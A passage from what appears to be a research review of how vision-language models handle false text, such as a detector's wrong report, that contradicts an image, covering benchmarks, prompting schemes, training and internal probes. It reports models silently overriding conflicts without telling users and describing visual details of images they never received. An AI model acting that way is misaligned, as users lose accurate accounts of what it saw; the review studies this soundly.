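Five of the six models did better with false text than with true text, possibly because the questions are about what is usual, while the grader accepts only what the picture shows. One question, for example, is about what food people usually heat in a microwave. If the picture shows ice cream and the text correctly describes it, nothing conflicts, and a model may reasonably answer "leftovers". False text conflicts with the picture, so the instruction to put the image first applies. If this explanation is right, the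 five models often detected the contradiction and followed the image.

Many of GPT-5.1's wrong answers can't be attributed to the false text. The model got about three quarters of the questions wrong without any text, and the false sentence usually supported the answer it would have given anyway. The drop in accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 92% rate at which it followed the text.

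The ordinary photos are more like the driveway example, because nothing in them is strange. On these photos, GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% without added text and 39.1% with a false sentence. Milder versions of the sentence had almost no effect. GPT-5.1 scored 62.5% when the sentence made the false claim briefly and without identifying details, and 64.1% when the sentence only hinted at the claim. On the odd scenes, the brief version raised GPT-5.1's score from 26.3% to 48.3%. A detector line such as "person, 0.82" is closer in length to the brief version. But the original sentences differed from the milder ones in detail, confidence and explicit references to the image, so it isn't clear which of these caused the drop.

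Results also varied with who wrote the text. When GPT-4o wrote new sentences for 100 of the odd scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with false text instead of 7.9%, and its score with true text rose to 93.0%. Lai and Huang kept the same pictures and correct answers but may have changed the questions, and clearer questions could explain much of both increases. Whatever the cause, the 7.9% isn't a general estimate of how GPT-5.1 handles false text.

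### A witness and an arbiter

Lai and Huang also tried to keep the false text from affecting what the model sees. Their procedure has two steps:

- As the *witness*, the model receives the image and the question but not the added text. It writes a report of what it sees and gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
- As the *arbiter*, the same model receives the question, the witness's report and the added text, but not the image, and gives the final answer.

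The arbiter has instructions to favour the witness if the witness's confidence is above 0.7 and its report contradicts the text. The arbiter may rely on the text if the confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the relevant detail. For comparison, the researchers graded the witness's report as an answer, ran the whole procedure with a witness that had read the text, and tried a single prompt with a stronger instruction to rely on the image. The scores are for the odd scenes with the original false text.

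| Model | One prompt | One prompt, stronger instruction | Witness's report alone | Arbiter, witness had read the text | Arbiter, witness had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 80.8 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 41.7 | 62.3 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
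| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 77.8 | 76.0 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

The full procedure did better than a single prompt for five of the six models and cut GPT-5.1's following rate from 92.0% to 8.4%. Hiding the text from the witness accounts for only part of this improvement. It raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points and four other models' scores by between 3.5 and 8.2, but lowered Kimi-K2.5's by about five. Much of the rest may come from instructing the arbiter to answer for this particular image and not for what is typical, which removes the ambiguity in the questions. GPT-5.1 scored only 11.8% when it wrote a description first, then answered with no instruction beyond using its best judgement. It scored 73.5% when a single prompt asked it to list the evidence from each source before answering.

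On the 100 scenes with GPT-4o's sentences, the procedure lost its advantage for three of the four models tested, which did better with a single prompt. The fourth, GPT-5.1, rose from 68.0% to 85.0% with the procedure.

A camera system could use the same arrangement by having the model describe the driveway before it receives the detector's report. The arbiter would then have both accounts in writing and could flag a disagreement, but it couldn't look at the photo again. If the witness overlooks a real person in the shadows and reports an empty driveway with a confidence of 0.9, an arbiter following its instructions would favour the witness over a correct detection. Lai and Huang caution that deployed systems may need to signal a conflict or ask for clarification when an image is ambiguous, but they didn't test for either.

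### Newer models compared with those of 2024

These results don't show a steady decline in text bias, because the two studies used different images, questions, warnings and measures. The text preference ratio covers only answers that match one source, while the following rate covers all answers. Claude Sonnet's 9.6% in the first study and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 54.0% in the second therefore don't show that the newer model is more biased toward text.

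Within each study, however, models differed widely. Text preference on photos ranged from 10% to 86% among the 2024 models, and following rates ranged from 14% to 92% among the newer ones. General ability doesn't seem to explain the second range, since GPT-5.1 was not a weak model. The two Qwen3-VL models share a base model and differ mainly in their later training, but the one trained to reason at length followed false text nearly four times as often as the other. An operator can't infer from a model's age or reputation how it will treat a false report.

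### Models that ignore their tools

In mathematics, models often make the opposite error and trust their own reasoning over a tool's result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters that solve problems by alternating between written reasoning and Python code, which a separate program runs. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the returned results. It found contradictions in 40% to 60% of the solutions with wrong final answers. In over half of the contradictions, the model that wrote the solution kept its own conclusion.

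Sometimes the model was right to do so, but often it wasn't. In each of 16 combinations of model and problem set, at least 15% of wrong answers came from solutions in which the tool had returned a correct result and the model ignored it. One problem asked for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. If $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

$$u + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}u - 9\right)^2,$$

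which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals $16 + 1 = 17$. The code returned 17, but the model had already reasoned its way to 18 and gave that as its answer.

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose uses the model's confidence in its code. They take the highest token probability at each of the $n$ positions in the code and calculate the geometric mean:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

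If $C$ is at least 0.96, their software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider the code and the reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. Accuracy fell when the threshold was set so low that the model always trusted the tool, or so high that it never did.

These results don't transfer directly to false detections. The models wrote the code, so rejecting a result may be reasonable because the code could be wrong. The confidence measure has no equivalent for a detector that runs separately, because the vision-language model doesn't generate anything for the detector to execute. And for some of the models, the prompt explicitly said they could choose not to believe the result.

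### Confidence, task and format

The maths models kept their conclusions, whereas LLaVA-NeXT stopped answering from the image. This may be because the maths models were more confident, because the tasks differed, or because the text was presented in a form they were less likely to follow.

Confidence has the best experimental support, at least for images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, built simple puzzles in which they could make either source harder to use. To make the image harder, they shrank or partly hid a coloured shape. To make the text harder, they replaced "the square is blue" with a statement that it had the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. They measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its answer, which is higher when it spreads its probability over more options. With $H_t$ for the text alone and $H_v$ for the image alone,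 the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}.$$

In all six models tested, the chance of following the text fell steadily as $\Delta H$ rose. The models differed in the value of $\Delta H$ at which they were equally likely to follow either source. Qwen-VL models followed the image even when the text was somewhat easier for them, while LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards the text.

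Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned a similar idea into a formula that resembles the one for combining a detector with a model. Taking logarithms of the odds turns multiplication into addition:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity with neither source present. $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts in log-odds that the text and the image each produce alone, and the $\beta$s are the weights the model gives those shifts. Under Bayes' rule, both weights equal 1 if the sources are independent evidence.

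The researchers tested four small open models on 2,765 questions, many of which used the false passages from Deng and colleagues. They degraded the images by blurring them and the text by replacing words. They fitted the formula's weights on cases with at most one source degraded, and the formula then explained 69% to 86% of the variation in new cases with both degraded.

With undamaged inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, presumably because the text states the answer and the model has to work it out from the image. A model can therefore give the image more weight and still follow the text. On documents, Qwen3.5-4B gave the text 0.66 times as much weight as the image, and the text was 1.44 times as strong. The product is 0.95, just below 1, so the model narrowly favoured the image. On real-world scenes, the figures were 0.675 and 2.88, giving a product of 1.94, so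 the model favoured the text. Models that seem to trust text blindly may therefore be responding mostly to stronger evidence.

This example applies the formula to the driveway with invented numbers. Suppose the model considers a person as likely as not before it has any evidence, and the report "person, 0.82" alone would make it 90% sure there is one. The table shows how sure it would be given both the report and the photo, for different photos and different weights on the text relative to the image. The lowest and highest weights are close to the lowest and highest ratios that Barua and colleagues measured, and the middle one weights text and image equally.

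| Weight of text relative to image | Clear photo (1% sure of a person from the photo alone) | Dark photo (20% sure of a person from the photo alone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4% | 48% |
| 1 | 8% | 69% |
| 1.45 | 20% | 86% |

In this example, darkness matters more than the bias. Even a model that favours images would give the two answers roughly equal odds at night. But nobody has measured how confident a model is when it has only a detector's report. The formula also doesn't describe what a model would write freely, because it covers only the odds between two fixed answers.

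The type of task also affects which source the answer follows, though possibly through the model's confidence. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that models favoured text on simple questions and shifted towards the image as questions became more complex. Depending on the task and model, the gap ranged from 56.8 percentage points in favour of the image to 74.4 in favour of the text. Barua and colleagues point out that harder questions might either weaken the evidence a model gets from the text or change the weight it gives each source. Measuring $e_T$ and $e_V$ at each level of difficulty would separate these explanations.

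For the maths models, the cause remains uncertain. A long derivation could make a model confident in its answer, but Xu and colleagues measured confidence in the code, not in the competing conclusion. Working with numbers can't be a sufficient explanation, because the data agents that Tao and Yin tested often accepted false numerical results. Having already written down an answer isn't sufficient either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had done that before it gave up most of its correct readings of medical images.

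Format can't explain all the results either, since Qwen3-VL-30B was still misled by the false message that a visible object was missing when the message came as tool output. But wording had a large effect on GPT-5.1, so format and phrasing can matter a great deal for some models. None of these experiments presents the same false claim both as a caption and as a detection line such as "person, 0.82", so they can't show whether the bare format of a detection makes a model more or less likely to accept the claim.

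## Studies of what models say: warnings, silence and invented detail

Scores that record only which source an answer follows don't show whether the model flagged a contradiction or silently corrected it, or whether it only repeated a false claim or also invented details about it. Several studies have therefore examined the content of the answers. None of them gives the model a detector's report, but they measure how often models flag a contradiction and how readily they describe something that isn't there.

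### Pointing out an error unprompted

*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on questions that contained a deliberate error. GPT-4o made the questions by adding one of seven kinds of error to existing maths questions with figures, and people reviewed the results. One altered question refers to "only four rings", although the image shows eight. The models received each of the 2,100 faulty questions twice, once alone and once with a request to check the premise for errors. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each answer identified the error, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

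The table gives the percentage of errors each model noticed. Yang and colleagues class four of the seven kinds of error as conflicts between text and image. The last column gives the percentage of answers to these conflicts that o3 judged to rely more on the image than on the text.

| Model | All errors, unprompted | All errors, after hint | Conflicts, unprompted | Conflicts, after hint | Conflicts, relied on image |
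|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 57.7 | 16.2 | 46.3 | 63.4 |
| Grok 3 | 15.1 | 58.1 | 12.8 | 51.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 39.1 | 3.4 | 33.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.9 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 13.9 | 51.3 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 5.6 | 48.6 | 3.3 | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 5.3 | 35.1 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 51.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5 | 30.9 | 3.4 | 28.3 | 49.2 |
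| Llama 3.2 11B | 4.1 | 21.7 | 2.3 | 20.5 | 38.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.7 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 23.8 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o pointed out about one error in 20 by itself and more than half after the hint. It could evidently recognise many of the errors it didn't mention, so its silence isn't good evidence that it missed them.

The last column also allows a rough estimate of silent correction. Claude Sonnet 4 relied on the image in 59.6% of its answers to conflicts but mentioned the error in only 3.4%, so in at least 56% it relied on the image without telling the user that anything was wrong. The same subtraction gives at least 52% for GPT-4o and 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these answers may not be corrections, because a model can rely on the image and still be wrong.

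Many of the "conflicts" are also unlike a false detection. They include bad grammar, misused terms such as a square's "radius", and questions that leave out a necessary fact. The researchers told GPT-4o to leave out facts that the image doesn't reveal, so the image can't contradict the text in those questions. Only one kind of error clearly covers the driveway case. For this kind, GPT-4o inserted a statement that contradicted either something visible, such as the number of objects, or another statement in the question. Models identified between 0.7% and 13.3% of these errors without the hint and between 9.3% and 39.0% with it. Yang and colleagues don't separate the visible contradictions from the purely textual ones.

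Models were best at noticing faulty reasoning steps, catching 13% to 51% of them unprompted. A maths question may discourage models from flagging errors, because it asks for a solution and gives them little reason to comment on the wording. A request to describe a driveway leaves more room to mention a disagreement with the detector, but it doesn't ask for one either.

### False text inside the photo

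A false report can also reach a model through the image. Some systems draw the detector's boxes and labels onto the photo, so the word "person" enters through the vision encoder instead of the text prompt. The closest experiment to this is in *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than POPE. The researchers used an image-editing model to change the writing on signs, shopfronts and vehicles in 5,111 photos, then asked 20 models where each photo was taken. In the conflicting version, the new text named a real place on another continent.

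The false signs raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. For 1,732 of the photos, the researchers could locate the false place on a map. Depending on the model, 6.5% to 20.1% of the guesses for these photos fell within 50 km of it. Removing the original text without replacing it also lowered every model's score, so a model that ignored all writing would avoid the false clues but lose useful ones.

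Li and colleagues studied flagging in only two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. One prompt told the model to describe the scene and the text separately and then label them "Consistent" or "Conflict". Another asked for the country and for the source the model trusted. Two further prompts asked for coordinates as well as a judgement on whether text and scene conflicted, and one of these also told the model how to handle a conflict. For a guess $d$ kilometres from the right place, the location score is

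$$100\,e^{-0.005d},$$

which is 100 for a perfect guess and about 50 at 138 km.

| Measure, on photos with conflicting text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled text and scene as conflicting | 35.2% | 13.9% |
| Trusted the text when naming the country | 37.7% | 56.8% |
| Reported a conflict, coordinates prompt | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| Location score, coordinates prompt | 38.3 | 15.1 |
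| Reported a conflict, prompt with added guidance | 49.0% | 19.3% |
| Location score, prompt with added guidance | 37.3 | 18.7 |

In the first two rows, the model that reported more conflicts also followed the text less. But the order reverses with the coordinates prompt, where GPT-4o mini reported more than twice as many conflicts as Gemini. How often a model flags a conflict therefore depends heavily on how the prompt asks about it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 35.2% might not hold under another prompt. That figure also doesn't measure how often the model warns users unprompted, because all these prompts asked about a conflict.

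Reporting a conflict didn't reliably lead to a better answer either. With the added guidance, Gemini reported conflicts more than three times as often, but its location score fell by a point. GPT-4o mini reported fewer conflicts, and its score rose. Gemini did better with the guidance on one photo from Virginia, though the averages show that this wasn't typical. The researchers had changed the writing in the photo to "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". Without the guidance, Gemini reported no conflict and placed the scene in Sydney. With it, Gemini reported a conflict, relied on the scene rather than the altered writing, and came within 6 km of the right place.

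The false signs differ from a false detection because they are visible in the edited photos. A model that mentions a sign reading "Bondi Removals" describes the photo correctly, and it needs some geographical knowledge to notice that the sign suggests the wrong location. A box labelled "person" around empty asphalt should be easier to question, although a model might treat the box as an authoritative annotation.

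### Explaining and locating a mismatch

A useful warning identifies the mistake and, ideally, the part of the image that contradicts it. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) tested models on both, using 5,606 sentences describing 2,569 images. Most of the sentences contained an error made by a captioning or image-generating model. Human annotators explained each error and drew a box around the relevant region, and the tested models had to do the same.

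GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 5, and the researchers multiplied these scores by 20. They scored each of the model's boxes by dividing the area it shared with the annotator's box by the total area the two covered. Two boxes of equal size score 0.3 when they share a little under half of their area. The table gives the explanation scores and the percentage of boxes that reached 0.3 and 0.7.

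| Model | Explanation, average | Explanation, wrong objects | Explanation, correct captions | Boxes at 0.3 | Boxes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 78 | 58 | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70 | 76 | 68 | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 70 | 64 | 30.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 60 | 74 | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 52 | 60 | 76 | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 | 54 | 82 | 17.3% | 6.0% |

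Every model explained errors about objects better than it explained errors on average, which is encouraging for false detections. The models were much worse at showing where the error was, but that may matter less for a detector's report, which already contains a box. The model only has to describe what is in the box, such as wet asphalt. An absent person also has no location, so it isn't obvious where a correct box would go.

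The ranking nearly reverses for correct captions. GPT-5 was among the best at explaining errors but the worst at handling captions that had none, presumably because it found fault with some of them. InternVL3.5-8B showed the opposite pattern, as would a model that rarely objects to anything. These scores aren't false-alarm rates, and GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own. But they suggest that a model's readiness to report errors can make it handle correct statements worse.

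All of these results come from models that were told to look for a mismatch. A security system could prompt its model the same way, but a high score wouldn't mean that the model would report a mismatch when prompted only to describe an image.

### Questions that take an object for granted

A false claim is harder for a model to flag when the question assumes it, as when camera software prompts a model to say what the person in an empty driveway is doing. Researchers can test this effect by asking both "Is there a dog?" and "What is the dog doing?" about a photo without a dog. Comparing the answers shows whether a model that can tell the dog is absent will still describe it.

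An early comparison is *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024), which introduced a test called HALLUCINOGEN. It pairs 3,000 everyday objects with photos and 3,000 diseases with chest X-rays, and some of the objects and diseases are present while others are absent. Each pair comes with 15 prompts of three types:

- Location prompts ask where the object is.
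- Context prompts ask about its surroundings.
- Counterfactual prompts ask what would happen if someone removed it from the image.

The table gives accuracy on everyday objects for four of the eleven models. The direct questions came from older tests such as POPE.

| Model | Direct question | All indirect prompts | Location | Context | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-OWL2 | 88.2 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
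| Qwen2-VL | 87.3 | 69.1 | 81.3 | 70.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5 | 64.2 | 82.2 | 59.5 | 47.3 |

Accuracy fell for every model, but the presupposition can't explain the whole drop. LLaVA-1.5 did better on the location prompts than on the direct questions, even though location prompts ("Where is the clock?"), like counterfactual ones ("What if we removed the clock?"), assume that there is a clock. The counterfactual prompts pose a hypothetical, so an answer that accepts the premise could be reasonable. A camera system also wouldn't typically use such prompts.

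Telling the models to answer "no" when the object was absent changed accuracy by about a point. Asking them to reason step by step lowered accuracy by up to 3.4 points. On the X-rays, the models scored close to chance even with direct questions (56% to 61%), so the indirect prompts had little room to lower accuracy further.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each test photo, they asked directly about a present object, a random absent object and a plausible absent one. They then asked for an attribute of the plausible absent object as though it were there. For a baseball scene, the three objects were a bat, a statue and a cap, and the last question was "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

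To find plausible objects, they measured how often pairs of objects appear together across the collection. For objects $a$ and $b$, the pointwise mutual information is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

The score for two objects is zero if they appear together as often as chance predicts, and higher if they appear together more often. For each candidate, the researchers added up its positive scores with everything visible in the photo, then chose the absent candidate with the highest total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 photos. An answer to the last question counts as correct if it doesn't accept the premise.

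| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Same object, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The last two columns cover the same objects in the same photos, so the difference between them gives a minimum for how often the question misled the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied 81.5% of the plausible objects when asked directly but rejected only 64.8% of the false premises, so it accepted the false premise for at least a fifth of the objects it could correctly deny. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share is at least 88%. These cases resemble commission errors, except that the misleading claim came from the wording of a question rather than an automated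 aid.

These five models are small and open, and larger ones may resist better. The labels are also biased towards one of the five, Qwen2-VL-7B. The researchers used Grounding DINO to check whether an object was absent, and ran Qwen2-VL-7B as a second check when the detector returned a low score. If Qwen2-VL-7B reported the object, the researchers did not count it as absent. This may partly explain why Qwen2-VL-7B scored highest on plausible absent objects.

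### Training a model to reject false premises

Khayatan and colleagues also trained two of these models on pairs of answers in which the image supported one answer better than the other. They produced many of the pairs by adding to the prompt a true or false hint about whether an object was present. A false hint is very similar to a false detection written into the prompt, but the researchers used the hints to create training examples, not to measure how often false hints change a model's answers.

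The training adjusts the model to lower the loss

$$-w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_+ - r_-)\big).$$

Here $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the changes in the log-probability of the better and the worse answer since training began. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The weight $w$ is largest when the two answers differ on whether an object is there.

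With 20,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rejection rate for false premises in the researchers' own test rose from about 6% to 85%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 58% to 83%. The improvement had a drawback, which appeared on a second test, CP-Bench, that contains equal numbers of true and false premises.

| Model | False premises rejected | True premises accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5% | 100% | 50.3% |
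| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained | 73.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2% | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained | 75.0% | 69.6% | 72.3% |

A model that rejected premises at random would average 50%, no matter how often it rejected them. The untrained models scored barely above that, while the trained ones clearly distinguished true premises from false ones. But the trained LLaVA also rejected more than a quarter of the true premises, which in a security system would include correct reports of a person in the driveway.

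### Descriptions of images the model never received

A false premise can lead a model to describe something even when the image contains no objects. Seth and colleagues replaced the photos with random noise and repeated their indirect prompts, so the right answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 69% of the location prompts but only 15% of the context prompts and 10% of the counterfactual ones, and mPLUG-OWL2 did about as badly. When asked about an object's surroundings, both models usually described them.

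*MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about images without providing the images. The models described visual details anyway. Their reasoning often described a picture that would support the answer they chose, without mentioning that they were guessing from the question or from general knowledge. The paper reports no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones the models wrote when they had an image.

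Some answers were correct even though the models cited visual features that did not exist. Accuracy also rose when the prompt merely named the dataset the question came from, which suggests that the models had learned patterns in the test questions. A correct answer with a detailed visual explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model looked at the image. This also gives less reason to trust the explanations from Claude models in the radiology experiment, where they cited the image in support of false findings.

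If a model wrote "a man in a dark hooded jacket is walking towards the garage", these details wouldn't show that the model had found anyone in the photo. A user would probably take them as confirmation of the detector's report, because a human witness who mentions a jacket has usually seen one.

Comparing runs with and without the image is more informative than reading the description. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two responses of a model $M$ to question $q$ as

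$$r^{\text{img}} = M(x, q), \qquad r^{\emptyset} = M(\emptyset, q),$$

where $x$ is now the image alone. The paper treats a response to a real image as a probable mirage on the basis of this comparison, because the output by itself can't reveal one.

The same method would work for a false detection. A researcher could run the driveway prompt, including the detector's report, with and without the photo and compare the answers. If the man in the hooded jacket appears in both, the photo probably contributed little to that detail. But the answer with the photo might also mention the lamp above the garage, which only the photo shows. The model would then have used the photo for the lamp but might still have invented the man, so researchers would need to compare each detail separately. A vague detail such as "a dark jacket" could also match by coincidence.

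### How the scoring changes the rates

These studies use different rules to count how often a model noticed an error. The table applies three of the rules to possible answers about the empty driveway, after the detector falsely reports a person. For unprompted answers, Yang and colleagues check whether the answer clearly describes a conflict. Seth and colleagues search for negative words such as "no", "not" and "never". Khayatan and colleagues have GPT-5 mini decide whether the answer indicates that the object is present.

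| Answer | Yang and colleagues | Seth and colleagues | Khayatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The detector lists a person, but the driveway in this image is empty." | Noticed | Accepted the person | Rejected the person |
| "A wet, empty driveway at night, with a lamp lit above a closed garage door." | Not noticed | Accepted the person | Rejected the person |
| "It is too dark to tell whether anyone is there." | Not noticed | Accepted the person | Rejected the person |
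| "A man in a dark hooded jacket is walking past the lamp, not far from the garage." | Not noticed | Rejected the person | Accepted the person |

Only the first answer flags the error, and only Yang and colleagues' rule separates it from the silent correction in the second row. The rule could still overcount warnings if a model reports some other inconsistency, because the judge is instructed to accept any conflict between the sources.

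The keyword search clearly misclassifies every answer except the third, which neither accepts nor rejects the claim that a person is present. Most models that reject a premise probably write something like "There is no person", which the search classifies correctly. Seth and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the answers, and its results generally agreed with those of the search.

Khayatan and colleagues report rejection rates of 6% to 65%, which are upper limits on how often models flagged an absent object. Their judge treats uncertainty, and any answer that doesn't mention the object, as a rejection. It receives the answer and the object's name but not the question. If a model replied "Red" when asked for the colour of an absent chair, the judge could count this as rejecting the chair, although the model had accepted it and invented a colour. The true rejection rates may therefore be lower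 than reported.

Part of the gap between unprompted and prompted flagging may also come from the scoring. In Yang and colleagues' study, an unprompted answer had to describe the conflict clearly and logically, while an answer after the hint only had to acknowledge it. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% unprompted to 55.1% after the hint, a difference probably too large for scoring alone to explain. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, the model had to choose between "Consistent" and "Conflict", so even a guess could count as noticing.

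Both studies also report these rates only for faulty inputs. The garden camera in the earlier example produced 67 reports of a dog, of which 49 were false. A model that flags 35% of the false reports, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the altered photos, would flag about 17 of them. If it also flagged 35% of the 18 true reports, it would flag about 6 more. About 73% of the flagged reports would then be false, the same percentage as among all 67, so the warnings would not help a user tell false reports from true ones. If the model flagged none of the true reports, every warning would be right. A test that contains only false reports would give the model the same score in both cases.

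## Studies of the model's internal processing

If a detector reports a person in an empty driveway and the model describes that person, it may have failed to recognize that the driveway is empty, or it may have represented the contradiction in its internal calculations but still answered from the report. The first problem calls for better vision, while the second calls for a change in how the model uses visual information it already has. Researchers often can't tell which problem occurred from the answer alone, so some examine the numbers the model computes before it answers. Their experiments use captions, questions and instructions that contradict the image, not detection reports.

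### Attention heads, probes and ablation

The language model passes its image and text vectors through a stack of layers, about 30 in many small models. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, and researchers call the result a hidden state. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, move information between positions. A head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones,

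$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts} v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is what the head takes from position $s$ and the weights $a_{ts}$ add up to 1. One head could carry the word "person" from the detection report to the position where the model writes its answer, while another carries information from the patches of wet asphalt.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. To detect a conflict between text and image, it might calculate

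$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training sets $w$ and $b$. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the conflict, but the model may not use it. A probe might also be able to tell whether a photo shows day or night, even when the model's answer doesn't depend on that.

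Ablation tests for use more directly. Researchers switch off a component, or replace its output with an average, and check whether the answers change.

### A photo of a dog captioned as a cat

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, 2025) gave four 7-billion-parameter models images with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked each model what was in the image or what the caption said, with five answer options that included both the object in the image and the one in the caption. The captions are about as short as a detection line, but they name a different object in place of the visible one instead of adding an object, as did the false descriptions that Deng and colleagues used.

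When an image and its caption conflicted, nearly every model reported the requested source less accurately than when it had that source alone, and most errors repeated the other source. Models differed in which source they wrongly repeated. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL correctly named the object in 91.7% of photos from the Pascal VOC dataset but in 34.5% of those from CIFAR-10, which measure 32 × 32 pixels. On the CIFAR-10 photos it mostly repeated the caption, which fits the earlier finding that models rely more on text when they are unsure of the image.

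To find the cause, Hua and colleagues trained one probe on the hidden states to identify the object in the image and another to identify the object in the caption. On Pascal VOC, both probes were very accurate after the first few layers, whether the question was about the image or the caption, so the models had kept both pieces of information.

A third probe had to distinguish matching pairs from conflicting ones. Its accuracy approached 100% in the last layers on Pascal VOC and peaked later than that of the first two probes, as expected if the model processes each source before comparing them. The probe could have memorised which labels go together, so the researchers also tested it on kinds of object left out of its training. In the middle layers, it was about as accurate on these as on the kinds it had been trained on.

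This is fairly strong evidence that small models represent an obvious conflict between text and image. The false captions used the same sentence patterns as the true ones, so the probe had to combine text and image to tell them apart. But the Pascal VOC photos each had only one labelled object, and a person half hidden in a dark driveway might produce a much weaker signal.

### The favoured source in the hidden states

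If the models represent both sources and the conflict, something else must decide which source they report. Hua and colleagues sorted the hidden states into clusters of similar states, without using any labels, and then checked whether the clusters matched the objects in the images or those in the captions. They measured the match with the V-measure,

$$V = \frac{2hc}{h + c},$$

where $h$ is higher when each cluster contains only one kind of object and $c$ is higher when each kind of object falls into only one cluster. A perfect match scores 1.

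Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states for CIFAR-100 photos clustered by caption even when the question was about the image. For these questions, the last layer's V-measure was 0.277 lower for the image than for the caption, and the model answered only 31.4% correctly. On Pascal VOC, the hidden states clustered by whichever source the question named. When that was the image, the V-measure was 0.567 higher for the image than for the caption.

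Across all models, collections and questions, this difference correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.94$. Some of that correlation is almost inevitable because the last layer feeds directly into the answer. The correlation shows where the preference appears but not what causes it.

### Router heads and promotion heads

To look for causes, Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by a number from −10 to 10. They did this in Qwen2.5-VL at the last position of the prompt, using 200 prompts from Pascal VOC, and found two kinds of influential head:

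- A *router head* favours whichever source the question asks about. Strengthening it makes the model more likely to report the image when asked about the image, and the caption when asked about the caption.
- A *promotion head* always favours the same source. Some promote the image and others the caption, regardless of the question.

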